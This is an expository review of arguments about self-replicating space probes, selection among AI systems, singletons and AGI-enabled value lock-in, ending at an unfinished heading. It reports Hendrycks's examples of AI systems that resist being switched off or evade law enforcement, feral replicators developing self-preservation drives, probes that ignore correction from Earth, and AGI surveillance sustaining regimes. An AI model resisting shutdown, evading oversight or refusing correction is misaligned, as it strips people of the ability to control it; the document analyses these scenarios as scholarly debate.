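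The following example starts with one upload whose descendants double in number every year. One unit of territory is the amount the settlers hold after the first year.

| Years | Copies (2ᵗ) | Territory (t³) | Territory per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 0.98 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 8,000 | 0.008 |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 125,000 | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

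For the first few years territory grows faster than the population, and each copy's share rises eightfold. By year 20 the share has fallen to less than a sixtieth of what it was in year 1. Slower copying only delays this fall. If the population doubled once a century, the table would be the same with centuries in place of years, and each copy's share would still collapse within 5,000 years, a small fraction of the time it would take to settle the galaxy.

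Copies need matter and energy, so no real population could keep doubling like this. The comparison shows that something other than new territory must stop the copying. If scarcity stops it, most copies live near subsistence, and those that spend resources on anything besides work or reproduction leave fewer descendants. A welfare system that guaranteed every new copy an income would soon go bankrupt.

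Secure property might protect those who chose not to multiply. Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and their interests eudaemonic, and he describes two ways others could outcompete them. They could lose what they own and die out, or they could keep it and survive in undiminished numbers while their share of all wealth shrank towards nothing. He counts even the milder outcome as a disaster, because the more efficient agents would take everything that nobody yet owned, which includes almost everything in space.

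### How a singleton would change what selection favours

One remedy is to prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Bostrom thinks engineers could make random copying errors negligible, but minds might still change in unexpected ways as they learned, added abilities or combined modules. A society might have to ban all experiments to rule that out. The remedy would also come too late, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if it left them more descendants.

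The other remedy is to change which types are fit, which laws can do because they are part of the environment that determines fitness. A ban on outsourcing would be expensive, because outsourcing is by assumption the cheapest way to do many tasks. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. Other kinds of agent could remain wherever they were useful. Property-owning robots without feelings might even increase the resources available to everyone else.

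Suppose outsourcers own half of an economy's wealth and increase it by 5 per cent a year, while people who keep their hobbies own the other half and increase it by 3 per cent. After 200 years the outsourcers are 47 times as rich as the hobbyists. If the government takes 1 per cent of the outsourcers' wealth each year and gives it to the hobbyists, both halves grow at 4 per cent and neither displaces the other. But a neighbouring country with only outsourcers and no such tax still grows at 5 per cent. If the two countries start equal, the neighbour is nearly seven times as rich after 200 years.

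For this reason Bostrom holds that only a singleton could control evolution. Any smaller power that protects hobbyists grows more slowly as a result, so selection starts again among the powers. Some might drop the protection in advance because they foresaw this. A singleton has no rivals, so it can be inefficient without being outcompeted. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or a shared moral code with some means of enforcing itself, and it might interfere very little in its members' lives.

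Hobbyists could in principle pay for their own survival without any government's help. Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that they would manage it. Stronger agents might rob them, or get laws passed that had the same effect. The hobbyists' values might change. And the survival of conscious, playful beings is a public good, so even if a million people want it, each can see that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else.

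In a footnote, Bostrom suggests how a singleton could police distant colonies. It could give every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including a law requiring colonisers to build the same desire into their offspring. Checks on each new copy would become stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could postpone large-scale settlement until it could do all this.

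Even if the chance that a launch produces a defector approaches zero, it may still be too high, because the number of launches keeps rising. If territory grows with the cube of the civilisation's age, t, the rate of launches into new territory grows with t², and the expected total number of defectors stays finite only if the chance per launch falls faster than 1/t³. By the time the civilisation was ten times as old, that chance would have to be less than a thousandth of what it had been. Under this scheme, humans would also set the original goals of the expansion but be unable to change its course later.

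### The rise of farming, and three ways to avoid a repeat

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi calls this kind of outcome an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that "almost no one would have chosen". The outcome need not be bad, but it must differ lastingly and significantly from what the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone partly dissatisfied, and competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as a regulated market.

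Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farmers tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. The writer Jared Diamond called this the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi argues that it was not a mistake, because nobody was in a position to choose.

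Much of modern life seems to escape competitive pressure. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this makes them less competitive, and some constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious advantage. He suspects that this freedom is temporary. People now live far above subsistence and can afford inefficient choices, but income per head cannot rise for ever if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth. Technology also changes too fast for selection to find the institutions best suited to any one stage of it, but selection would have time to do so if progress slowed.

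Competition could also change what the competitors want, so that a later generation that gained the power to choose would choose differently. Selection might make software workers enjoy their work more, or fear failure more. Either change could raise output, so selection for productivity alone would not favour the happier workers.

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could prevent an evolutionary future:

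- A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread.
- Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited their own licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, and they did the policing themselves.
- A strong defensive advantage could let a group ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

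If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who gives each condition an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a lower bound of 12.5 per cent. They would have to be almost 80 per cent confident that each condition holds to push the bound below 1 per cent. Assadi does not defend any particular figure, but argues that dismissing the possibility takes a good deal of confidence about the distant future. The bound fails, however, if competition might happen to produce what people would have chosen anyway, and anyone who expects extinction first has to scale it down.

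Rivals usually fail to coordinate because they hide information or cannot commit to keeping a promise. Advanced AI might help with both problems. Assadi mentions robots that two sides would build together to enforce a treaty, and AI systems that would show each other their code to prove they would keep their promises. He is cautious about such ideas. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked correct but secretly gave false results. The winning program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead. Machine-learning systems may be even harder to check, because their code reveals so little about what they will do.

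Bostrom's singleton covers both a world government and a permanent, enforceable agreement between powers, so the two accounts differ mainly over defence. If space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than taking it, Assadi's third condition could protect a group that wanted to live inefficiently, even without a singleton. But to get a share of the unclaimed stars, the group would have to compete for them before turning to its own way of life.

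### Selfish machines and domesticated ones

Some researchers expect this kind of selection to begin with AI systems on Earth. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that such systems will meet the three conditions for selection described earlier for probes, because companies and armies will adapt them to different uses, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever performs best. He expects the process to favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it.

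In one of Hendrycks's examples, one AI system is easy to switch off, while its competitor is so involved in its owner's daily business that removing it would be a nuisance. Owners will switch off the first kind more often, so the second kind will spread. In another example, a firm tells its system not to break the law, while a rival firm tells its system not to get caught. The rival's system has more options and will tend to do better. If systems can eventually edit their own values, Hendrycks expects "fitness convergence", in which systems that come to value their own spread above everything else displace the rest.

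Hendrycks doubts that cooperation, which often benefits animals and people, would protect humans from AI systems. He argues that AI systems would have reason to return favours only while humans had something to offer, and that they would be more closely related to one another than to people. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that Hendrycks's conclusion does not follow. Dog breeding meets the same three conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from mating, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. In their view, Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of selection to show that it will act on AI systems, then predicts results that are typical only of blind selection, in which nobody decides what survives.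 They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. They judged that humans fully controlled which AI systems reached the market, which made those systems domesticated. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and may build AI weapons.

Their objection to the general argument is sound. The three conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. Competition does not always make products more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and Boudry and Friederich argue that nuclear power became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that rival suppliers would skimp on safety.

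The comparison with dogs works less well for the system that is hard to switch off. At every step, a human owner chooses to keep it because removing it would be inconvenient. Each owner may choose sensibly while owners as a group breed something that none of them wanted, as in Assadi's farming story. Boudry and Friederich answer that regulation, liability and customers' demand for safety can set the terms on which products compete. That may be right, but it depends on someone being able to impose the same rules on every competitor.

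### When there is no breeder

Domesticated animals go feral when they escape human control and choose their own mates. By the same test, a replicator at another star is feral from its first copy, because no human decides whether it reproduces or which of its copies survive. Boudry and Friederich largely agree with Hendrycks about this case. They would expect drives for dominance and self-preservation to emerge in AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls selection a proven source of selfish and aggressive creatures that works as well in software as in living things. By contrast, he thinks the more common worry, that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power as a means to its goals, rests on contested assumptions.

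Two parts of their reply might still apply to probes. The first is that feral copying leads to evolution only if the copies vary. Most computer viruses spread without a breeder but do not evolve, because nothing produces new variants. Replicators that copied themselves exactly would not evolve either.

The second is that intelligent machines would take over the breeder's role. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligent system would submit to a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution" when it could design its own successors. This is a good point within a single lineage, because a probe that understood its own design could reject any daughter whose goals had changed, and do so more reliably than any dog breeder selects dogs. But foresight within each lineage does not stop selection between lineages that differed from the start. Bostrom's argument about taxes applies here too,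 because a power that ends selection within itself still faces selection among powers. The planners could escape that selection only if a single plan bound them all, which would again be a singleton.

So the comparison with domestication is a fair answer to Hendrycks while people decide which systems to copy, but it gives little reassurance about machines built to copy themselves where nobody can reach them. Even among those machines, the most successful type need not be aggressive. If most stars are empty, a machine that copies itself quickly and reliably and never fights could do better than one that takes territory by force.

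### The price of a singleton

A singleton would bring a process that nobody otherwise controls under someone's control, though not necessarily the public's. Bostrom warns that creating one could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Under Assadi's definition, a dictator who fixed the course of history according to a plan would also have prevented an evolutionary future. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a worldwide totalitarian state would be unusually stable because its rulers would see no better society elsewhere and could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Even a well-meaning world government might decay without competition, a danger Assadi takes from Hanson.

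To hold selection back, a singleton has to last. Assadi notes that a government which ruled for a million years and then broke up would have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time for which the Earth can support life, and competition would resume among its successors. A singleton must also have no outside rival and no internal challenger who could overturn its basic rules. These features would also make a bad singleton difficult to remove. Even with them, an encounter with another civilisation could bring competition back.

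How much control people would give up depends on how much the singleton had to settle permanently. A government that limited copying, allocated unclaimed stars and enforced property rights could leave nearly everything else open, including the choice of who ran it. Near Earth, where messages take hours at most, people could keep correcting such a government for as long as its constitution let them. They would lose much less control than under unrestrained competition, though this would be little help to anyone who ended up under a dictatorship instead.

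A singleton would give people less control among distant stars, because even a democratic one would have to fix its basic laws before launch and could not count on amending them afterwards, though somebody would at least have chosen those laws. Postponing settlement, as Bostrom suggests, would give engineers time to make the probes obedient. It would also give people time to find out whether they wanted to keep the singleton while they could still change it.

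## The view that replicators would fix their makers' goals in place

Other researchers worry that someone will choose the long-run future too early and that nobody will be able to change it afterwards. This differs from the futures Hanson and Bostrom describe, which nobody chose. If machines copy their goals exactly and guard them against change, the people who set those goals at launch could decide what happens across the galaxy for longer than the human species has existed.

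Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in detail that such stability is possible in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023, first published online in 2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. The paper is mostly about governments and other institutions on Earth, but much of its reasoning applies more easily to a lineage of probes.

### Goals that could outlast their makers

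Finnveden and colleagues compare five pictures of the distant future. In the first, humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years. In the second, selection pushes life towards maximal reproduction. In the third, moral reflection leads everyone to the same higher goal, and in the fourth, people's choices stay unpredictable for ever. They defend the fifth, in which people could make many features of society stable for millions or trillions of years, in many different forms, so a great deal depends on what happens early. They accept that someone could reasonably expect the second outcome, but deny that it is inevitable.

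Their claim breaks into three assertions, all of which assume that AGI exists:

1. People could preserve detailed specifications of their values and goals far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build AGI-run institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently and faithfully, until something outside stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop.
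3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

All three claims are about what is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They consider the claims about storing information and surviving disruption solid. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals as they learned, because nobody can yet list and rule out every possible cause of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, where an institution could give up all progress and so avoid most situations that might change its mind. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

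Probes could not stagnate so completely, since each one has to deal with a star system that no machine has visited. But if their design were finished, they might need to learn only local facts, such as where the metals are, and those seem unlikely to change their goals.

The paper defines lock-in as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about some important feature of the future. Extinction counts, and so would the moment when independent groups had sent probes in so many directions that worldwide coordination became permanently impossible. Hanson's race could therefore be a lock-in even if the racers' values kept changing. Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

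### Why past regimes did not last

History seems to count against the idea. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and no government has lasted close to a million years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that governments have fallen for reasons that AGI could remove, and they discuss four of these reasons.

**Outside intervention.** The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without invading. Japan had almost stopped using guns but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A world government would face neither danger, and nor would a lineage of probes if no other lineage could reach its territory in force.

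**Ageing and death.** New leaders often want different things from old ones, and Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. AGI systems would not age, and backups in many places would protect them from accidents and assassins. If Sandberg is right, though, the absence of ageing would add little stability by itself, and most of the stability would have to come from removing the other causes of change.

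New conditions can change people's values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Changes caused by new technology should stop at technological maturity, when a civilisation has discovered all the major technologies. Finnveden and colleagues think it implausible that, even before then, a new invention would let a weak faction overthrow a dominant one that could make as many loyal AGI systems as it liked.

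**Internal rebellion.** Coups usually need soldiers or security forces to take part or stand aside, and loyal machines would do neither. They could also watch everybody else. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight graphics processors, which together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain. At that price, assigning one AGI to watch one person day and night would cost about $88,000 a year. Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall a long way, and think a regime could manage with far less surveillance than this.

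A lineage of probes would avoid two of these problems. Its machines do not age, and no restless population lives among them unless the makers send one or tell the machines to create one. In these respects, lock-in would be easier with replicators than with any government.

### The two large assumptions

The argument assumes that people can align AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals they intend. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for AGI. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only a fairly easy version. The systems could be about as capable as humans and have slightly different values from their makers. They could also be slow and expensive to check, because a dominant institution could ban cheaper, less trustworthy competitors.

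That last concession depends on no competitors remaining. If several groups are hurrying to launch probes, one that spends 50 years checking its machines may find that others have already taken the nearest stars. Alignment could therefore be hard for a company in a race even if it would be easy for a world government with no rivals.

Michael Plant, commenting on the online version of the paper by Finnveden and colleagues, saw a tension between the worry that people will use aligned AI to lock in their values and the common warning that alignment will fail. Finnveden answered that the paper is about what people could achieve with enough time and effort, and that even pessimists usually grant that alignment is achievable with enough of both. They doubt that people will manage it before building dangerous systems. If people fail, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up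 ruling the world, so failure would not bring back the old instability of human politics.

The other large assumption is that no rival can interfere. The institution in the paper starts with uncontested military and economic power, and it has to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing institution. It may also have to prevent unauthorised space travel, since a group that escaped could build a rival civilisation. This danger would probably disappear once the institution had sent out its own settlement wave and controlled all reachable resources. Launching first could therefore be a way to lock in values, as well as something a locked-in regime might do later.

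Alien civilisations are an exception, because one might be stronger than the institution it met. Finnveden and colleagues cite modelling suggesting that humans will probably not see one for billions of years. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach, and an institution that dominated the remaining ones by then would never meet an outsider again.

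If each expedition leaves with the same stable values, colonies can keep those values without exchanging messages. They would not need a galactic government, which Tipler thought the speed of light made impossible. Two colonies that later meet may have developed different methods, but they could have the same rules for settling such differences.

Jim Buhler, whose work on expansionist values is discussed above, asked whether lock-in would then need an institution. If an AI system kept its goals in a separate file that learning could not affect, it would preserve them by default unless one of those goals was to accept correction. Finnveden agreed that the paper's safeguards against drift would be mostly irrelevant for such a system. He had mainly imagined minds like human ones, in which values are mixed up with habits and intuitions, so one system has to check another.

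### MacAskill's case that the future could settle soon

The philosopher William MacAskill extends this argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues against the view that, apart from extinction, nothing done today will matter in a million years because later events will cancel out its effects. History looks like constant change, but it could still settle into a lasting state, as a roulette ball keeps moving until it drops into a slot.

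He describes four technologies that could give people lasting control over the future:

- **AGI-run institutions.** A government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in many places. It could then reload the original from time to time to check that its successors still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means.
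- **Immortality.** Had Stalin been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- **The design of new beings.** A ruler who could choose the preferences of the next generation would not need to watch it, because it would have no wish to rebel.
- **Strong self-modification.** A religious zealot might alter his own mind so that no evidence could ever shake his faith.

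Three further developments could protect that control from disruption: technological maturity, a concentration of power in very few hands, and defence-dominance.

Replicators combine several items on this list. Each is a designed being that can last indefinitely through its copies and may carry the whole constitution with it. MacAskill, though, includes space settlement mainly because star systems may be easy to defend. If they are, whoever gets them first can keep them for ever, so the rule for handing them out matters a great deal. "Finders keepers" would favour the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour the richest. Owners might later sell or give away some of their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

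He also thinks the allocation could happen soon after AGI arrives. He estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. However, a civilisation might not be able to capture that much sunlight so quickly.

### How a short hold on power becomes a long one

This can happen without anyone planning a million years ahead. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar process, in which a regime keeps improving its technology and only gradually decides what to make permanent.

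How well this works depends on how fast the risk of failure falls. If each period is twice as long as the one before, 17 periods add up to about 1.3 million years. A regime with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period would have only a 17 per cent chance of surviving all 17. If the risk instead started at 10 per cent and halved each period, the chance would be about 81 per cent. To have a good chance of lasting that long, the leaders would have to get much better at keeping power as the periods grow longer.

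Rulers would have a selfish reason to seek lasting stability. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up technological and political change so much that people might live through many wars and shifts of power in an ordinary lifetime. Even rulers who only wanted to survive would have to make their world far more stable than it would otherwise be. Once they had done that, making the stability last hundreds or thousands of times longer might take little extra effort.

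MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, this would be like learning enough by 2100 to move from even odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction. Most of the uncertainty would remain, but a single century out of millions would have settled a large part of the question. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction and AI takeover. The figure is his own judgement rather than the result of a model, so it is mainly useful for showing how much weight he puts on the argument.

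### Objections from rivals and from history

Three years before that paper, Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) criticised an earlier version of the argument, from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson argues that living for a long time does not keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last almost indefinitely, yet they often change what they want, and software "rots" as people modify it. He adds that immortality would not help anyone take over the world, because a world of competing immortals is easy to imagine. He thinks a permanent takeover could happen only if a single AI system quickly became more capable than everyone else combined, which he considers unlikely. Even then, he expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

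His examples show that surviving does not by itself make institutions stable, but they are weaker evidence about institutions that try hard to stay the same. A firm, for instance, cannot restore its founders from a backup and ask them to approve its new strategy. The objection about takeover has more force against a world government than against probes. MacAskill's later paper allows for several powers that each lock in their own territory, or that bind one another with treaties that AGI systems enforce. If stars are easy to defend, no power would need to control everything to lock in its own territory.

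Hanson also notes that values could stop changing for the opposite reason, because competition in a stable universe had selected the fittest ones. Selection can therefore lead to lock-in. A lineage's goals might drift until they suited the frontier perfectly and then stay fixed for ever, although nobody had chosen them.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's paper, suggested that several locked-in powers with incompatible goals would fight or compete, and that natural selection would then keep the future open. This is partly right, since unchanging lineages can still grow at different rates, but selection could act only on the values present at launch. If each power could hold its territory, even those that lost the competition would keep what they had.

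Philip Trammell worried that stability might weaken a competitor, because keeping duplicate copies of data takes extra storage. Finnveden replied that this would be a serious handicap if a civilisation duplicated everything, but a minor one if it protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers. Probes would probably need to protect even less.

Wei Dai thought the paper addressed the wrong question. He argued that if the only workable way to lock in a set of values meant losing 99 per cent of the universe's potential value, that loss would matter more than the fact that lock-in was feasible. He worried, among other things, that AI systems might abandon their original goal because of a persuasive but mistaken argument. Finnveden suggested that a civilisation could guard against this by being "unreasonably conservative", confining most AI systems to narrow jobs and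 letting none do anything that resembled philosophy, though he added that this seemed a bad idea.

Dai's point should discourage careful founders, who would want the machines to keep learning what is worth doing. But the founders most likely to want lock-in are those who are certain they are right or who care only that the machines keep obeying, and the point would not discourage them.

### Keeping authorship while losing steering

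Lock-in and loss of control can occur together, even though one seems to come from machines that change too little and the other from machines that change too much. Founders who launch perfectly faithful probes choose the goals, but they lose the ability to steer as soon as the probes stop taking orders. The same launch can give a dozen founders more power over the future than any emperor ever had and leave billions of other people with none. Those who had no say in the launch, including everyone born later, did not choose the goals, so steering was the only control they might have had.

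Even the founders get the future they intended only if they specified the goal correctly. Backups and loyalty checks preserve whatever goal the machines have, including any mistakes in it. Finnveden and colleagues say that a group could reasonably hand over control to an AGI that mostly shared its values, because the alternative might be many imperfect handovers from one human generation to the next. That is sensible when the mismatch is small and stays small. But a flaw that hardly matters on Earth could matter a great deal once the machines had acted on it across a billion stars, and by then they would be protecting it as carefully as the rest of the goal.

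The same safeguards also make the goals harder to correct. If a probe compares its current goals with an original copy and resets itself when the two differ, it will erase better instructions from Earth along with any corruption. It cannot distinguish an improvement from a fault unless its makers specified in advance which changes to accept.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A probe built this way might accept changes to its goals from a recognised authority on Earth. Its makers would then have to fix permanently who that authority is and how the probe recognises it. Anyone who captured the authority, or learned to forge its messages, would gain control of every probe in the lineage.

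Some founders would not want such an arrangement. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes decision-makers who know that moral arguments would change their minds, so they irrevocably commit their resources to their original purpose before hearing those arguments. Launching replicators that ignore all messages would be a very effective way to do this, and it would bind the founders themselves as firmly as their grandchildren.

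Repeated short commitments might also lead to lock-in by accident. MacAskill suggests in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) that a temporary constitution could give people time to reflect before they wrote a longer-lasting one. One commenter, Jacob Watts, replied that a series of ever longer-lasting constitutions could also describe society sliding gradually into lock-in.

### One launch and its possible outcomes

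Suppose 12 officials of a powerful government authorise a launch in year 0. They tell the probes to fill every star system with people who live under the officials' religious law. The frontier advances at 10 per cent of the speed of light, including stops. By year 200 the officials' successors have rejected the law and want settlers to choose how to live. Their options depend on how the officials built the probes.

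If the machines copy their goal perfectly and ignore messages, the officials' successors cannot redirect them. In year 200 the frontier is 20 light-years away and still moving outward. Every colony pursues the goal that the 12 officials chose, and nobody can change its course.

The officials may also have written the goal badly. For example, the machines might measure success by counting acts of worship, find that simple devices can perform the rituals with fewer resources than people, and fill each system with these devices. The lineage would then be perfectly stable but serve nobody's wishes. The officials might notice the mistake five years after launch and be as helpless to correct it as their successors.

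If the officials had told the probes to obey whatever government lawfully succeeded theirs, their successors would fare much better. A radio message sent in year 200 would reach every colony on its way out and overtake the frontier about 22 years later. But a dictator who lawfully took over the government in year 400 could restore the old law the same way. A frontier moving close to the speed of light would also stay ahead of such messages for thousands of years, and the government at home might change its mind many times before they caught up.

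If the goal drifts, the officials also lose control over it. Colonies in different directions end up pursuing different goals. Some may by chance adopt the freedoms that the successors wanted, but later drift could remove those freedoms.

The successors might give up on the first machines and launch their own. If theirs advance at 20 per cent of the speed of light from year 200, they overtake the original frontier in year 400, 40 light-years from home. As long as neither side can conquer the other, the officials' law then applies only inside that small sphere, and the successors decide what happens nearly everywhere beyond it. If the first frontier had moved at 99 per cent of the speed of light, a second one at 99.9 per cent would have caught up only about 22,000 light-years out, by which time the officials' machines could have claimed a large part of the galaxy. Founders who want their choice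 to be final therefore have a reason to launch the fastest probes they can, before anyone has time to object.

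## The view that expansion should be delayed or limited

If a launch can decide the future of the galaxy before most people have had a say, delaying it is an obvious precaution. Several writers recommend this, though not always because they distrust machines. Some fear that settlers of any kind would end up fighting one another, and others that one settlement among thousands would eventually destroy the rest. They all see the launch as the last point at which people on Earth could reliably prevent the outcome they fear.

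### Deudney's case for staying home

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, makes the fullest case in his book *Dark Skies* (2020). He opposes what he calls space expansionism, which he describes in Lit Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space* as the belief that humans can and should go into space, to their great benefit. Expansionists often present settlements as insurance, because people elsewhere would survive a disaster on Earth. Deudney thinks the settlements would create more danger than they removed. The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb, in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023), lists the six dangers Deudney names:

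- Settlement would create new occasions for war, and more violent ones.
- Technology for steering asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it.
- Settlers might abandon restraints on dangerous technologies that governments on Earth had kept in place.
- Totalitarian rule would become more likely.
- Settlers would diverge, in bodies and beliefs, until they were aliens to one another.
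- New technology would bring dangers that nobody can yet foresee.

The fourth danger comes from life in an artificial habitat, where a few people would control everyone's air, water and light, as Bleddyn Bowen explains in a review of the book.

Deudney concludes that people should stay on Earth for at least a few centuries, and possibly forever. According to Cody Fenwick's *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022), Deudney's argument is mostly about Mars and space stations, since he thinks other stars are out of reach on any timescale worth considering. He also says little about advanced AI. Bowen notes that Deudney does not argue against robotic science, and Deudney observes that exploration needs people less and less as probes get cheaper. A ban on human colonies alone would therefore be insufficient, because the first self-replicating machine could leave the solar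 system as a science mission.

The Space Review also objects that geopolitical theory was developed on Earth, where France and Germany always share a border, while the distance between Earth and Mars varies from about 55 million to 401 million kilometres. Gottlieb replies that many of the dangers would arise even if no one settled Mars, because people will probably alter their bodies and build superintelligent AI anyway. Gottlieb adds that asteroid defences would work better from several launch sites than from one. These are good answers about the solar system, but they are less reassuring about other stars, where no one at home could respond in time if something went wrong.

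### Torres and Ćirković on war between the stars

Torres extended the argument to other stars in a 2018 article for the journal *Futures*, drawing on Deudney's then unpublished book, and wrote a popular version for *Nautilus*. The article argues that settlers on different planets would change through natural selection, and probably much more through technology that alters brains and bodies. They would also develop their own languages, religions and governments. Eventually one group might fail to understand another's motives, or doubt that the other group was conscious.

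Distrust would then lead to what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. One group builds defences, which its neighbour cannot tell from preparations for an attack. The neighbour arms itself, and the first group responds by arming further, although neither wanted a war.

Within a country, people escape this problem by giving a state a monopoly on legitimate force, the arrangement Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. Torres thinks distance would prevent a Leviathan among the stars. The reported planet Gliese 581 d is 20.4 light-years away. News of an attack there would take 20 years to reach Earth, and police travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 82 years to arrive. Threats of retaliation would not work well either, because with billions of groups a victim might never learn who had attacked. A frightened group might attack first, and Torres concludes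 that settling space could make human extinction more likely.

Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler, who studied the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and estimated that a government can control only places its messages can reach within about three months and its army within about six. Gottlieb puts the limit at roughly six light-months from the capital, though the three-month limit for messages would halve that. Mars is well within both distances, but the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, is far beyond them.

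The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, disputes nearly every step of this argument. He argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin come from natural selection, and that beings who copied themselves as software would lose these traits. But fear alone can create a security dilemma, even without them. He also weakens his own case by arguing that a machine devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips and fill the universe with its values. That would be selection between lineages, and it would favour whichever machine expanded best.

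Ćirković is more convincing about weapons. Torres had written of weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take tens or hundreds of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. However, an attacker could kill the galaxy's inhabitants without scattering its stars. Hostile replicators could do this one star system at a time, using energy they found on the way.

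Ćirković also doubts that anyone would fight over stars. Defenders could draw on all their industry and destroy anything worth stealing, while billions of other stars would be undefended. If holding a star system is much easier than taking it, neighbours would have less to fear from one another.

His moral objection is that minds and cultures will diversify on Earth too, where enemies live much closer together. If diversity leads to war, he argues, Torres's reasoning would also justify repression on Earth, and the worst crimes in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks diversity is dangerous in itself. But Torres's argument also depends on distance, because a government on Earth can respond in time. Ćirković compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those in ancient empires, but Kohler's figures for real empires are in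 months. The moral objection applies more directly to Deudney, since keeping everyone on Earth for centuries would mean stopping those who wanted to leave. Fenwick notes that Deudney does not adequately address this.

Finally, Ćirković warns that if humans stay at home, another species may take the galaxy, and Earth would be an easy target if Torres is right about conflict. Torres assumes that no such species exists. This warning and the danger of natural disaster are both much stronger arguments against staying forever than against waiting. Ćirković cites the traditional estimate that an asteroid has about a 1 in 100 million chance per year of wiping out humanity. At that rate, waiting 1,000 years would add a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction by asteroid.

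Torres's argument applies to self-replicating machines only if they diverge after launch or rival founders send out different ones, because exact copies of a single design would have much less reason to treat one another as threats.

### Stone's argument from many independent settlements

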